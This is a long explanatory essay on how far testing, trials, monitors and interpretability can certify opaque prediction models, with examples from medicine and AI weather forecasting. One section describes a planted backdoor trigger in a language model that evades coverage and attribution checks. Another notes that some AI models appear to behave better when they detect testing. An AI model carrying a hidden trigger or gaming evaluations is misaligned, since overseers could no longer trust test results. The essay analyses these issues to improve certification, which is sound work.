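Researchers call a prediction performative if making it affects the outcome. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats this as a distribution shift caused by deploying the model. For example, a bank that predicts a borrower may default will charge a higher interest rate. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) points out that the higher rate changes the borrower's finances. The higher payments may help cause the default.

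Retraining a model on recent data, the usual response to distribution shift, can recreate the asthma problem. Suppose a model correctly estimates that a group of patients has a 30% risk of dying, and doctors treat everyone whose risk exceeds 20%. With treatment, only 10% die. A new model trained on those records will estimate a 10% risk for similar patients, so doctors will stop treating them and the death rate will return to 30%.

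In the first half of the 20th century, the economist Oskar Morgenstern thought that effects like these made reliable economic forecasting impossible. Any forecast with enough authority would change economic activity, and so would invalidate itself. *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes the later reply that a forecaster can allow for the reaction, at least in principle. Traffic provides a simple illustration. Imagine that a bridge has a 30-minute delay if nobody announces one, and that each announced minute persuades enough drivers to stay away to cut the delay by half a minute:

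actual delay = 30 − ½ × announced delay.

Announcing a 30-minute delay produces a delay of only 15 minutes, but announcing a 20-minute delay produces one of 30 − 10 = 20 minutes, so the forecast comes true. Such a self-consistent forecast exists whenever the outcome changes continuously with the forecast and both stay within the same limits.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that social events can always be predicted accurately and efficiently, however the predictions affect the data. But it also shows that these accurate predictions are often undesirable. A bank run is the classic example. If a trusted forecaster announces that a sound bank will fail, depositors withdraw their money and it fails, but if the forecaster announces that it will survive, they leave their money there and it does. Both forecasts would be accurate, so accuracy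 can't be the reason to prefer one.

### Google Flu Trends and the sepsis alarm

People's behaviour can also undermine a model by changing its inputs. In 2008 Google began estimating flu levels in the United States from people's searches. Its engineers had compared 50 million common searches with official records of doctor visits and kept the 45 that tracked those visits best. On data they had held back, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures, which took a week or two longer to appear.

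Google Flu Trends then missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic. After Google revised it, it began to overestimate flu. In the winter of 2012–13, its estimate of the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness was more than double the official figure. David Lazer and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2014 that its estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011. A simple projection from two-week-old official figures was more accurate.

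Lazer and colleagues suspected that Google had contributed to the error. Its search engine had started suggesting related searches and offering possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms, so people may have searched for flu more often without being any sicker. Combining search data with the official figures still gave better results than either alone, so the searches contained useful information. Google stopped publishing its estimates in 2015.

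The Epic Sepsis Model had a wider effect on medical care. Epic, which makes software for patient records, supplied the model to hundreds of US hospitals to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. They measured an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model raised an alert in 18% of hospitalizations, yet Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis.

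Epic disputed the study, partly over what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but objected that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes alone. Hospitals bill for sepsis after doctors have recognized it, so a model can do well on that measure by detecting signs that doctors already suspect it. Such a model may give doctors little new information.

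A later study of nine hospitals found that the model performed worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggested that the model might be most useful in hospitals with less sick patients, but those hospitals also have fewer sepsis cases to detect. In 2022 Epic revised the model, changed its definition of sepsis and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it.

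Van Amsterdam and colleagues say the Michigan result might have a more favourable interpretation. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients heading for sepsis, the model flags 60, and early antibiotics prevent it in 40 of those. The records then show 60 cases of sepsis, only 20 of them flagged, so the model seems to have missed two-thirds. Whether anything like this happened depends on how doctors responded to the alerts, which the AUC doesn't measure. To find out whether the alerts helped or harmed patients, researchers would have to compare patients' outcomes with and without them.

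### What simulated patients can show

In October 2026, *Science* published Microsoft's study of MAI-DxO, an AI system that diagnoses patients step by step. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

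The patients were simulated. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier account of the work, describes the test. The system or the physician sees two or three sentences about a patient and then asks questions or orders tests. A second AI model has the full case file and reveals a finding only when asked for it. If the file doesn't mention a test, this model makes up a plausible result, because answering "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies and flagged eight as possible problems, but agreed that none had given the diagnosis away. A third model grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a grade of 4 or more counts as correct.

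This is a much better test than a multiple-choice exam, because the system has to work out what to ask. The grading also partly reflects treatment, since a diagnosis gets a 4 only if a doctor who accepted it would treat the patient largely correctly. But the correct answer is fixed before the test begins, just as a storm's path doesn't depend on the forecast, and a simulated patient can't bleed after an unnecessary biopsy or get worse while waiting for a scan.

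The score therefore doesn't measure how many patients would be better off. On the emergency cases, the AI system correctly diagnosed 33 more patients in every 100 than the physicians. If 25 of those 33 would have received the same treatment anyway, at most eight could benefit, and some others might be harmed by extra tests. The physicians also worked alone, while hospital doctors would normally consult specialists about a baffling case.

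Microsoft plans to test the system at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where it will help assess patients in emergency waiting rooms, according to KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). EconoTimes reports that researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians who examine the same patients independently. That will show whether the system is still accurate with real people, who forget things and describe their symptoms badly. To show that more patients recover because of it, researchers would have to compare patients treated with and without it.

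### Can a trial replace an explanation?

A randomized trial can make that comparison without anyone understanding the model, which is why London thought that medicine could rely on opaque systems as it relies on unexplained drugs. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomized trial, in which chance decides which doctors have access to the model. The effect of using it is then

average outcome with access − average outcome without access.

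This design also avoids an ethical problem. Caruana and colleagues point out that it is usually wrong to randomize patients' care just to collect unbiased data. But in a cluster-randomized trial, every doctor can still choose the treatment that seems best, and some have an extra source of advice.

Such trials have produced good evidence for some opaque systems. In a Taiwanese trial that Lin and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2024, a neural network analyzed the electrocardiograms of 15,965 patients and alerted doctors to those at high risk of dying. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the warning group had died, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That is about one fewer death for every 140 patients, although the difference was barely statistically significant. If a warning led doctors to save a patient, it served its purpose but made the network's predictions less accurate.

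The mammography trial described earlier, which compared AI-supported screening with two human readers, also counted cancers that appeared between screenings. These are often cancers that a reader missed or that grow fast. In the final results, published in January 2026 and covering about 106,000 women, there were 1.55 of these cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The trial showed that the AI-supported method was no worse, but the difference was too small to show that it was better.

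The main drawback of such trials is their size. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from p₁ to p₂ at the usual level of significance, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

patients. To detect a fall from 10% to 9%, that is about 13,500 in each group. If chance assigns doctors instead of patients, the number rises again, because patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes. With 100 patients per doctor and a correlation of only 0.01 between them, it roughly doubles, to about 54,000 patients in all.

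Trials also take time. The mammography researchers began enrolling women in 2021 and published the final results almost five years later. A developer may release several new versions of a system in that time, and a trial of one version is weaker evidence about the next, particularly if nobody knows what changed inside the network.

Even without a new version, the result may not apply elsewhere. A warning that a patient may die helps only if doctors can act on it, so a system that saved lives in one hospital might achieve nothing in another with no free intensive care beds. To judge whether the result will apply, we need to know how the warning led to better care, not how the network read the electrocardiogram. Some predictions can't be tested this way. A central bank has only one economy, so it can't publish its inflation forecast in half of the country's markets and keep it secret in the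 others.

A favourable average can also hide harm to a minority. If a model raises the survival rate by 2 percentage points for 900 patients and lowers it by 10 points for another 100, the average still improves by 0.8 points. Researchers can check groups separately, but they have to think of the right ones, and small groups give uncertain results.

The pneumonia project had planned a clinical trial. A trial of the neural network might have exposed the asthma problem, but only after asthmatics who had been sent home began to die. The researchers found the danger before enrolling any patients because one of the weaker models was readable.

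## How much can testing certify?

When nobody can interpret a model, as with the pneumonia networks, most of the evidence about it has to come from tests. Certifying a system means stating, with good reason, that it meets a given standard under given conditions. The simplest evidence for that is a series of tests without a failure.

Suppose each test has the same probability p of failure, whatever happened in the others. The chance of passing all n tests is

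(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

This probability drops to 5% when pn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. If the failure rate were above 3/n, the chance of a perfect record would be less than 5%, so statisticians conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n. After 300 tests without a failure, this upper limit is 1%. A single failure among the 300 would raise it to about 1.6%.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons, some of whom claimed that no patient had died in their series of keyhole operations. After 100 operations without a death, the true death rate could still be as high as 3%.

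By the same arithmetic, a county that wants to know that a model badly misplaces fewer than 1 hurricane landfall in 100 would need to see 300 landfalls without a bad miss. Fewer than two hurricanes strike the United States in an average year, so the test would take more than 150 years. Including storms from elsewhere would add cases, but not enough. Even if a model had made no gross error in any of the 178 cyclones that Chalumeau and Renard evaluated, its rate of gross errors could still be 1.7%.

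### One failure in a billion hours

Aircraft engineers face a much harder version of this problem. A widely quoted target for critical equipment on airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this takes 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure. Yet the target isn't excessive. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that, at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

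Testing many copies of a system at once still takes too long when failures must be extremely rare. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight. If engineers ran 10,000 copies side by side, they would wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

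Butler and Finelli found one exception, which at first seems to include weather models. The expected test time is

(time per test × inputs handled per mission) / allowed chance of failure.

If each test takes a tenth of a second, a flight computer that handles 10 inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing, but a system that receives one input a day needs only 1.3 years. An AI weather model issues a few forecasts a day and can produce each one quickly. But testing a forecast also requires knowing what the weather did, and new weather can be observed only as it happens. Developers could run the model on a billion invented weather maps, but they would have no real outcomes to check the forecasts against. Comparing the forecasts with those of a physics-based model would show only how often the two models agree.

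In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini's *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on* revisited their earlier argument and reported a similar change for software in general. Cheaper computers had allowed far more simulated tests, so more of the doubt was now about whether to trust the simulated conditions and the program that judged the answers.

Repairing faults as they appear brings diminishing returns, because the most frequent faults show up first. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analyzed, making the average time between failures 3.6 times longer took nearly 12 times as much testing. Learned systems are harder to repair because their developers usually can't correct a single faulty line. They retrain the network instead, which may change its behaviour anywhere.

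Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a clean record implies about the future. For someone who starts with no idea of the failure rate, the chance that a program will run for another t hours after t₀ hours without a failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000, but only about a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. Someone who already had strong reasons to trust the program could be more confident, but mostly because of those reasons rather than the test. For example, a person who concludes from a 1,000-hour test that a program has an even chance of running for a million hours must essentially have believed that before the test.

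Something other than the test therefore has to justify the belief. Bridge builders have a well-tested theory and can make a bridge stronger than it needs to be. Software engineers often point to the success of earlier products, but this supports only modest confidence. If all we know is that a developer's first eight systems met the standard, the chance that the ninth will do so is (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 90%. Even this estimate assumes the ninth is similar to the others, and engineers have no agreed way to measure similarity between programs.

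Engineers also cannot get around the problem by having several teams write separate programs and comparing the results. If two programs each fail on 1% of inputs and their failures are independent, both will fail together on 1 input in 10,000. But if all the failures occur on the hardest 2% of inputs, where each program independently fails half the time, both will fail on 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.5%, of inputs, which is 50 times as often. In experiments, separately written programs have failed together more often than independence implies. Training AI weather models on the same archive can also cause them to share errors, so agreement among five such models is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent ones.

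These arguments apply most directly to systems that act without anyone to correct them, such as flight controls. Nobody expects a weather forecast to be wrong only once in a billion hours, and people can plan for its errors. Littlewood and Strigini stressed in 2011 that they had not proposed a fixed limit on what testing can establish, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence. But for forecasts of rare disasters, the limit is low because there are few cases to test them on.

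### How many trials are there in 40 years of weather?

An event that happens on average once a century at a given place has a chance of

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33

of appearing there in 40 years. An archive of that length holds about 58,000 weather maps, yet it is twice as likely to contain no example of the event at that place as to contain one.

The 3/n rule also assumes that the tests are independent, and weather forecasts for neighbouring places and successive days are not. Mariya (2026), in *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Weather Forecasting*, measured the effect of this dependence on temperature forecasts by a small neural network. Each forecast came with a range that should contain the true temperature 90% of the time. The global grid had 2,048 boxes, equivalent to about 1,660 after adjusting for their smaller area near the poles. But the ranges for different boxes tended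 to miss together, so the results varied from day to day as if there were only 432 independent boxes for forecasts one day ahead, and 256 for ten days ahead.

The misses also came in runs. In forecasts made five days ahead, if the range for a place missed one day, it missed the next day 39% of the time. When Mariya shuffled the days, this fell to 11%. With a 39% chance of continuing, a run lasts 1/(1 − 0.39), or about 1.6 days, on average. If failures come in runs of L days, n days offer only about n/L separate chances to see a run begin, so they are about as informative as n/L independent trials. Statisticians call n/L the effective sample size. The upper limit on the failure rate after a clean record then rises from 3/n to about 3L/n. For a year of daily forecasts, the limit is 0.8% if failures are independent, 1.3% if they last 1.6 days, and about 8% if they last 10 days, as they might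 when a weather pattern gets stuck.

### Error margins for an opaque model

Past errors can also show how wide a forecast's margin of error should be. Conformal prediction sets that margin without assuming anything about how the model works, which makes it attractive for opaque systems.

Suppose a forecaster has 99 past temperature forecasts, ranks them by the size of their errors and finds that the 90th smallest error is 3°C. The forecaster then gives tomorrow's temperature as the model's prediction plus or minus 3°C. If tomorrow's error is like the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the enlarged ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and so within the margin. With m past errors and an allowed miss rate of α, the margin is the error ranked (m + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and the guarantee is

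P(the outcome falls within the margin) ≥ 1 − α.

Here, "like the others" means that the errors are exchangeable, so putting them in a different order wouldn't change their joint probability. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable, but daily weather is not, because today resembles yesterday more than it resembles a day last summer. *Gaussian Process Decorrelation for Spatiotemporal Deep Learning-Based Snow Water Equivalent Prediction* (2026), which applies the method to mountain snow, states that such dependence prevents it from establishing the usual guarantee. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025), the loss of coverage is small and has a calculable limit if the dependence fades quickly enough. A change in the climate or in the model's inputs requires other methods.

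Even where the guarantee holds, it applies only to the average over all cases. If the margin contains the outcome on 95% of ordinary days and 45% of stormy days, and one day in ten is stormy, the overall figure is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. That meets a 90% guarantee, even though the margin fails on most stormy days, when people need it. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) cites proofs that no method can guarantee the stated coverage for each particular input without further assumptions about the data. In Mariya's tests, the margins were right about 90% of the time overall, but on one day in twenty they covered no more than about 86–88% of the globe, a modest shortfall that the average hides.

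A newer version of the method adjusts the margin as results come in and doesn't need exchangeable data. Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*, applied it to three leading models, including GenCast. For a 90% target, each miss widens the margin by 0.9η and each success narrows it by 0.1η, where η is a chosen step size. One miss therefore cancels nine successes. Adding up all the changes over T forecasts gives

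share of misses = 0.1 + (final margin − initial margin) / (ηT).

If η is 1°C and the margin grows by 3°C over 100 forecasts, the share of misses is 13%. If the total growth is still 3°C after 1,000 forecasts, the share is 10.3%. As long as the margin stays within fixed limits, the share approaches 10%, however the weather behaves.

The models' original ranges were mostly too narrow, and they covered extremes less well. Asch and colleagues defined extremes as values in the top 5% for the place and date. The adjustment brought overall coverage almost exactly to the target. It also improved coverage of extreme temperatures but barely helped with extreme rain, and its guarantee does not apply to extremes alone.

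This long-run guarantee doesn't ensure that the forecasts are useful. A forecaster could meet it by giving a range of −100°C to 100°C on nine days out of ten and an impossible range on the tenth. Asch and colleagues show that their ranges are not useless in this way, because scores that penalize needlessly wide forecasts hardly changed. But that is an additional test result, which the guarantee doesn't imply.

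### Models with the same score

When several different models fit the data equally well, the data do not determine which of them training will produce. Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification. Suppose a mast has two wind sensors that agreed throughout the training data. A model that estimates the wind as

w₁ × sensor 1 + w₂ × sensor 2

fits perfectly whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1. Then sensor 2 ices up and reads zero in a wind of 100 km/h. A model with all its weight on sensor 1 still reports 100 km/h, one that divides its weight equally reports 50, and one that uses only sensor 2 reports calm. No test on data from the working sensors could have shown which model was better.

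In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google showed that this happens in practice. They trained networks to detect eye disease in photographs, changing only the random starting weights. The networks did about equally well on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. The cyclone experiment on FourCastNet also found differences that ordinary test scores didn't reveal, although its models were trained on different data.

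Developers can look for underspecification by training several versions of a model and finding inputs for which their predictions differ. Such differences are a useful warning, but agreement is less reassuring because every version may have learned the same mistake.

### What a test sample cannot reveal

*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) proves that two models can behave very differently in use even if they match on everything a tester could calculate from a sample of inputs, the right answers and the models' outputs. Those calculations include accuracy, calibration and conformal coverage.

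The proof constructs such a pair. Let s(x) be the score that a sound model gives to input x, where a positive score means yes and a negative score means no. The compromised model is the same except for a large weight W on one extra input, v:

s′(x) = s(x) + W × v.

In the certification data, v is always 0, so the two models give identical outputs and no statistic can distinguish them. After deployment, v is sometimes 1. If W is 8, a score of −2 (a 12% probability) then becomes 6 (99.8%). When Shakhovska and colleagues simulated this, the two models' test results matched to within rounding error. Once v became active, the sound model was right 82% of the time and the compromised one 41%.

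The extra input could be a trigger that an attacker has planted, or a sensor channel that stays silent except in emergencies. It doesn't have to be exactly zero during certification, because if it varies only slightly, the two models' test results also differ only slightly.

The proof is correct, but the conclusion that Shakhovska and colleagues draw from it is too strong. They argue that detecting such a failure before deployment requires access to the model's structure, such as its weights or its sensitivity to each input. Where a company keeps these secret, they say, certification against this kind of failure must move to a setting with such access. But the theorem covers only samples from the certification distribution. The two models are different functions, so a tester who deliberately sets v to 1 will see them disagree without looking inside either. If the compromised model reports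 its scores, the tester can even measure the hidden weight from outside:

W = s′(x with v = 1) − s′(x with v = 0).

This is the model's sensitivity to v, which Shakhovska and colleagues class as structural information.

The tester has to suspect v, however. The simulated model has about a dozen inputs, so trying each one is easy. But a global weather map contains millions of numbers. If a trigger requires 40 yes-or-no inputs to have particular values, a random test will hit it about once in a trillion attempts.

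Access to the model's structure doesn't remove this difficulty either, as their experiments show. They adapted a language model to predict which messages on the app Telegram would be widely forwarded, and planted a trigger phrase in a fifth of the training examples of one kind. When they added the phrase to test messages, the model misclassified 99% of them. Conformal coverage on clean messages didn't reveal the trigger. An analysis of which words influenced the model's answers didn't reveal it either, because the clean messages didn't contain the phrase.

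In a simpler text model, the same kind of analysis did respond to a planted cue, but its measure of change rose only from 0.10 to 0.18. Shakhovska and colleagues elsewhere accept values up to 0.20, so the compromised model would have passed.

The theorem does establish that an ordinary test sample cannot rule out failures that depend on conditions absent from it. To find such failures, people must either choose inputs outside the sample or examine the model, and both are far easier for someone who knows where to look. Understanding the phenomenon can help. A meteorologist knows to try an ocean warmer than any in the archive, but has no particular reason to try an arbitrary pattern of numbers that happens to make the network fail.

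A related problem is that some recent general-purpose AI models show signs of recognizing when people are testing them. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its test results are weaker evidence of how it will behave in use. This problem doesn't apply to a weather model, which receives only weather maps and has no concept of a test.

### Stress tests, monitors and proofs

A stress test runs a model under deliberately difficult conditions, such as Hakim and Masanam's artificial storms in Pangu-Weather. It can show that the model is unreliable in those conditions, but a pass shows only that the model handled the cases tried.

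Engineers can often conclude more from stress-testing a physical structure than from stress-testing software. A bridge that holds twice its normal load will hold its normal load, because the strain on it increases steadily with the weight. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually has no such relationship, and they regard stress tests of software mainly as a way to find faults. AI weather models' forecasts can also change abruptly. Pangu-Weather turned an artificial low-pressure system into a hurricane only if the system started out strong enough, so a test just below that threshold would reveal little about what happens above it.

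Stress tests also don't give a failure rate, because the testers chose the cases. To calculate one, they need to know how common each condition is:

overall failure rate = sum of (share of cases in each condition × failure rate in that condition).

If a model fails in 20% of cases with an unusually warm ocean, and such cases make up 1% of its use, they add 0.2 percentage points to its overall failure rate. They add more if such cases become more common, even if the model stays the same.

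A runtime monitor checks a system in use and warns its users when conditions no longer resemble those in which the system was tested. Shakhovska and colleagues built one that works without access to the right answers. They trained a model on Telegram messages from January 2026 and applied it to later months. By May its error rate had risen from 13% to 35%, and its conformal coverage had fallen from 95% to 81%, well below the 90% target. The monitor's warning signal rose until March but then fell slightly, while the error rate kept climbing. When the researchers let the model decline the 30% of cases that the monitor rated riskiest, its error rate on the rest was 23%, compared with 29% for all cases. The monitor was useful, but the remaining error rate was still too high for the model to be considered safe.

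A monitor that compares inputs with the training data can show that today's weather map is unusual by the measures it uses, but not that the forecast is right. It may also miss the most dangerous cases, because a storm that will become the strongest on record can start as an ordinary area of low pressure that resembles the training data.

Formal verification can cover cases that nobody has thought to try. It is a mathematical proof that a property holds for every input in a stated range. Take one unit of a neural network, with the output

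max(0, 2a − b),

and suppose a lies between 1 and 1.1 and b between 0.5 and 0.6. The smallest possible output is 2 − 0.6 = 1.4, and the largest is 2.2 − 0.5 = 1.7. This short calculation covers infinitely many inputs, and a verifier can pass the limits on to the next layer and continue to the end of the network. With the weights of the compromised model, it could calculate the range of scores as v goes from 0 to 1 and find the swing of 8, even if nobody suspected that input.

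In a large network, however, these limits tend to become too wide to be useful, because the simplest methods assume the worst case at every unit at once. A 15-day forecast widens them further because it runs the network up to 60 times in succession.

People also have to choose the right property to prove. Verifiers often try to show that a small change in the input produces only a small change in the output. That would be reassuring for a network that reads road signs, but it would suggest a fault in a two-week weather forecast, because the atmosphere is chaotic and small differences grow large over that time.

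Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof applies to a formal description of a system and its surroundings, which may not match reality. In 2011 they complained that nobody was collecting evidence on how often properties that engineers had "proved" later turned out to be false. A verifier might prove that a weather model never predicts negative rainfall or winds above a stated speed. But proving that its forecasts are accurate would require a formal description of what the atmosphere will do, which nobody has.

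## What can examining a model's internals certify?

People who understood how a network computes its forecasts might find a fault that ordinary tests miss, without first finding the input that triggers it. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to gain that understanding by studying a network's weights and internal activity. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that people need it most when verifying that a model lacks some capability, because behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present.

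### Four ways of looking inside

Input attribution estimates how much each part of the input affected the output. A common version calculates how much the output would change if one input value changed slightly. It might show that a hurricane's predicted landfall depends most on the pressure over the Bahamas, but it wouldn't show how the network uses that pressure.

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read some quantity, such as a storm's position, from a larger network's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it, as Vafa and colleagues warned in their study of orbits.

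Researchers have to decide in advance what a probe should look for. A sparse autoencoder instead breaks the model's internal activity into many components, called features, and researchers then work out what each one corresponds to. A feature that is active wherever there is a cyclone is still only correlated with cyclones.

To find out whether the network uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature, run the network again and see whether the forecast changes. Such interventions provide the best evidence of the four methods, but they can mislead too. Suppose a network predicts a storm if either of two features is active. When both are active, removing either one alone changes nothing, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Language models sometimes compensate for missing parts in a similar way, which researchers call the hydra effect.

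### Explanations that look right but aren't

In *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025), Schuster and Boge describe several failures of input attribution. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues made saliency maps for trained image networks and for networks with random weights. Some methods produced very similar maps for both, so those maps could not have shown what the trained networks had learned. Other researchers shifted all the input values by a constant and adjusted the network so that its predictions stayed the same, yet several kinds of map changed. In an example from Rudin, the map explaining why a network classified a photograph of a husky as a husky looked much like the map explaining why it might be a flute.

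Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, also often disagree. LIME fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour for cases close to the one being explained. SHAP divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs by averaging what each adds when combined with different sets of the others. If the two methods give different causes for the same diagnosis, a doctor has no obvious way to decide between them.

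Schuster and Boge therefore propose two requirements for trusting an explanation. Each method should explain similar cases similarly and different cases differently. Different methods with the same aim should also agree about a given case. If two methods give explanations X(z) and Y(z) of a prediction z, and we put them in a comparable form, agreement means that

distance between X(z) and Y(z) < ε,

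where the tolerance ε depends on the use. To guard against methods that agree about everything, Schuster and Boge add that their explanations should differ when the cases do.

These are sensible minimum requirements, and a saliency map that ignores the network's weights would fail them. But Schuster and Boge acknowledge that consistent explanations can still be wrong, and usually nobody has a correct explanation to compare them with. Methods can also share a weakness. LIME and SHAP both alter the inputs, often in ways that make them look unlike real ones. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited this by building classifiers that discriminated by race on real records but not on altered ones, so both methods could produce explanations that showed no sign of the discrimination.

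### How a sparse autoencoder works

Most studies of the internals of weather models have examined GraphCast. It represents the globe as a mesh of 40,962 points, stores 512 numbers at each, and updates them in 16 layers before converting them back into a weather map. Each of these numbers, called a neuron, may respond to several unrelated things, so reading them one by one reveals little.

MacMillan and Ouellette trained sparse autoencoders on the activity of the eighth layer over 40 years of weather. Call the 512 numbers at one point v. Their main autoencoder turns v into 4,096 feature strengths, α, and then uses those strengths to rebuild it:

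α = TopK(E(v − b))
v̂ = Dα + b.

Training adjusts the arrays E, D and b to bring the rebuilt v̂ as close as possible to v. TopK keeps the 32 largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. Each column of D is one feature, a fixed pattern across the 512 neurons. The autoencoder therefore describes the activity at each point as a sum of at most 32 of the 4,096 patterns, plus the constant b. Because so few patterns can be active at once, training favours patterns that recur, such as one for cyclones or hot desert afternoons.

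The training used no labels, so MacMillan and Ouellette compared the features afterwards with maps on which people had marked cyclones. They scored each feature by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged points that lie in a cyclone) with recall (the share of cyclone points that the feature flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The best feature had an F1 score of 0.48 for identifying cyclone points, compared with 0.01 for the best single neuron. For example, if there were 100 cyclone points and a feature flagged 100 points, 48 of them correctly, its precision, recall and F1 would all be 0.48. This score is better than it sounds, because there were about 10,000 points outside cyclones for every point inside one, so flagging points at random would score almost zero.

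As a control, they trained another autoencoder on a copy of GraphCast with random weights. Its features also rose and fell with the time of day and the seasons, because the weather does, so these rhythms are not evidence that a network has learned anything. Most of the random network's strongest features marked fixed regions of the globe, while the trained network's looked more like weather patterns. But they made this comparison by eye and gave no cyclone score for the random network, so the control doesn't show how much of the 0.48 is due to GraphCast's training.

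Two other features followed the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which is not among GraphCast's inputs or outputs. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the model inferred the ice from the state of the atmosphere, though they note that they have shown only a correlation. GraphCast also receives information about location and the time of year, and a feature that combined these could follow the edge of the ice without representing ice.

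### Making a predicted hurricane stronger

The evidence for the cyclone feature is better because MacMillan and Ouellette also intervened on it. At every step of a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida, they multiplied the feature's strength by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5. They added back the part of the activity that the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct, so that nothing else changed. The predicted storm weakened when they reduced the feature and strengthened when they increased it. The largest increase produced a runaway, unphysical hurricane. With the smaller changes, the storm kept roughly the same track, and its winds still balanced the pressure around the eye.

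The feature therefore affects how strong a hurricane GraphCast predicts. It is less clear whether GraphCast uses this feature to represent hurricanes, because later layers may have restored the balance between wind and pressure after the intervention.

The method did less well with other kinds of weather. For atmospheric rivers, which are long, narrow bands of moist air, a single neuron scored 0.30, which was higher than the score of one of the autoencoders. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that this is because atmospheric rivers are closely correlated with water vapour. They found no feature for blocking, in which a stalled weather pattern diverts the usual flow of air, and the best score was 0.1. Blocking can cause long heatwaves, so the lack of a recognizable feature for it is a serious gap for anyone hoping to audit the model.

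### Five autoencoders and five leading features

Two autoencoders can describe the same network activity with different features. Suppose the activity at some point is (1, 1). An autoencoder with the features (1, 0) and (0, 1) describes it as one unit of each. Another, with the feature (0.71, 0.71), describes it as 1.41 units of that feature. Both rebuild the activity, but the first uses two components and the second uses one. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same part of a language model from different random starting weights, and found that the autoencoders shared only about 30% of their features.

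Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, examined how much this matters in GraphCast. They used 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019 and trained five autoencoders on the eighth layer, changing only the random seed. In each, they looked for the feature whose active area overlapped best with the cyclones. Its median F1 ranged from 0.345 to 0.512. (They calculated F1 separately for each time, so these scores are not directly comparable with the earlier 0.48.)

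The leading feature's margin also varied, with an F1 0.308 higher than the runner-up's in one autoencoder but only 0.027 higher in another. In one of the five autoencoders, a different feature followed the storms' pressure pattern more closely than the leader did. Liu and colleagues did not try to match individual features across the autoencoders, so some may have close counterparts. But if a regulator required a weather centre to monitor "the cyclone feature", which feature the centre monitored would depend on a random seed.

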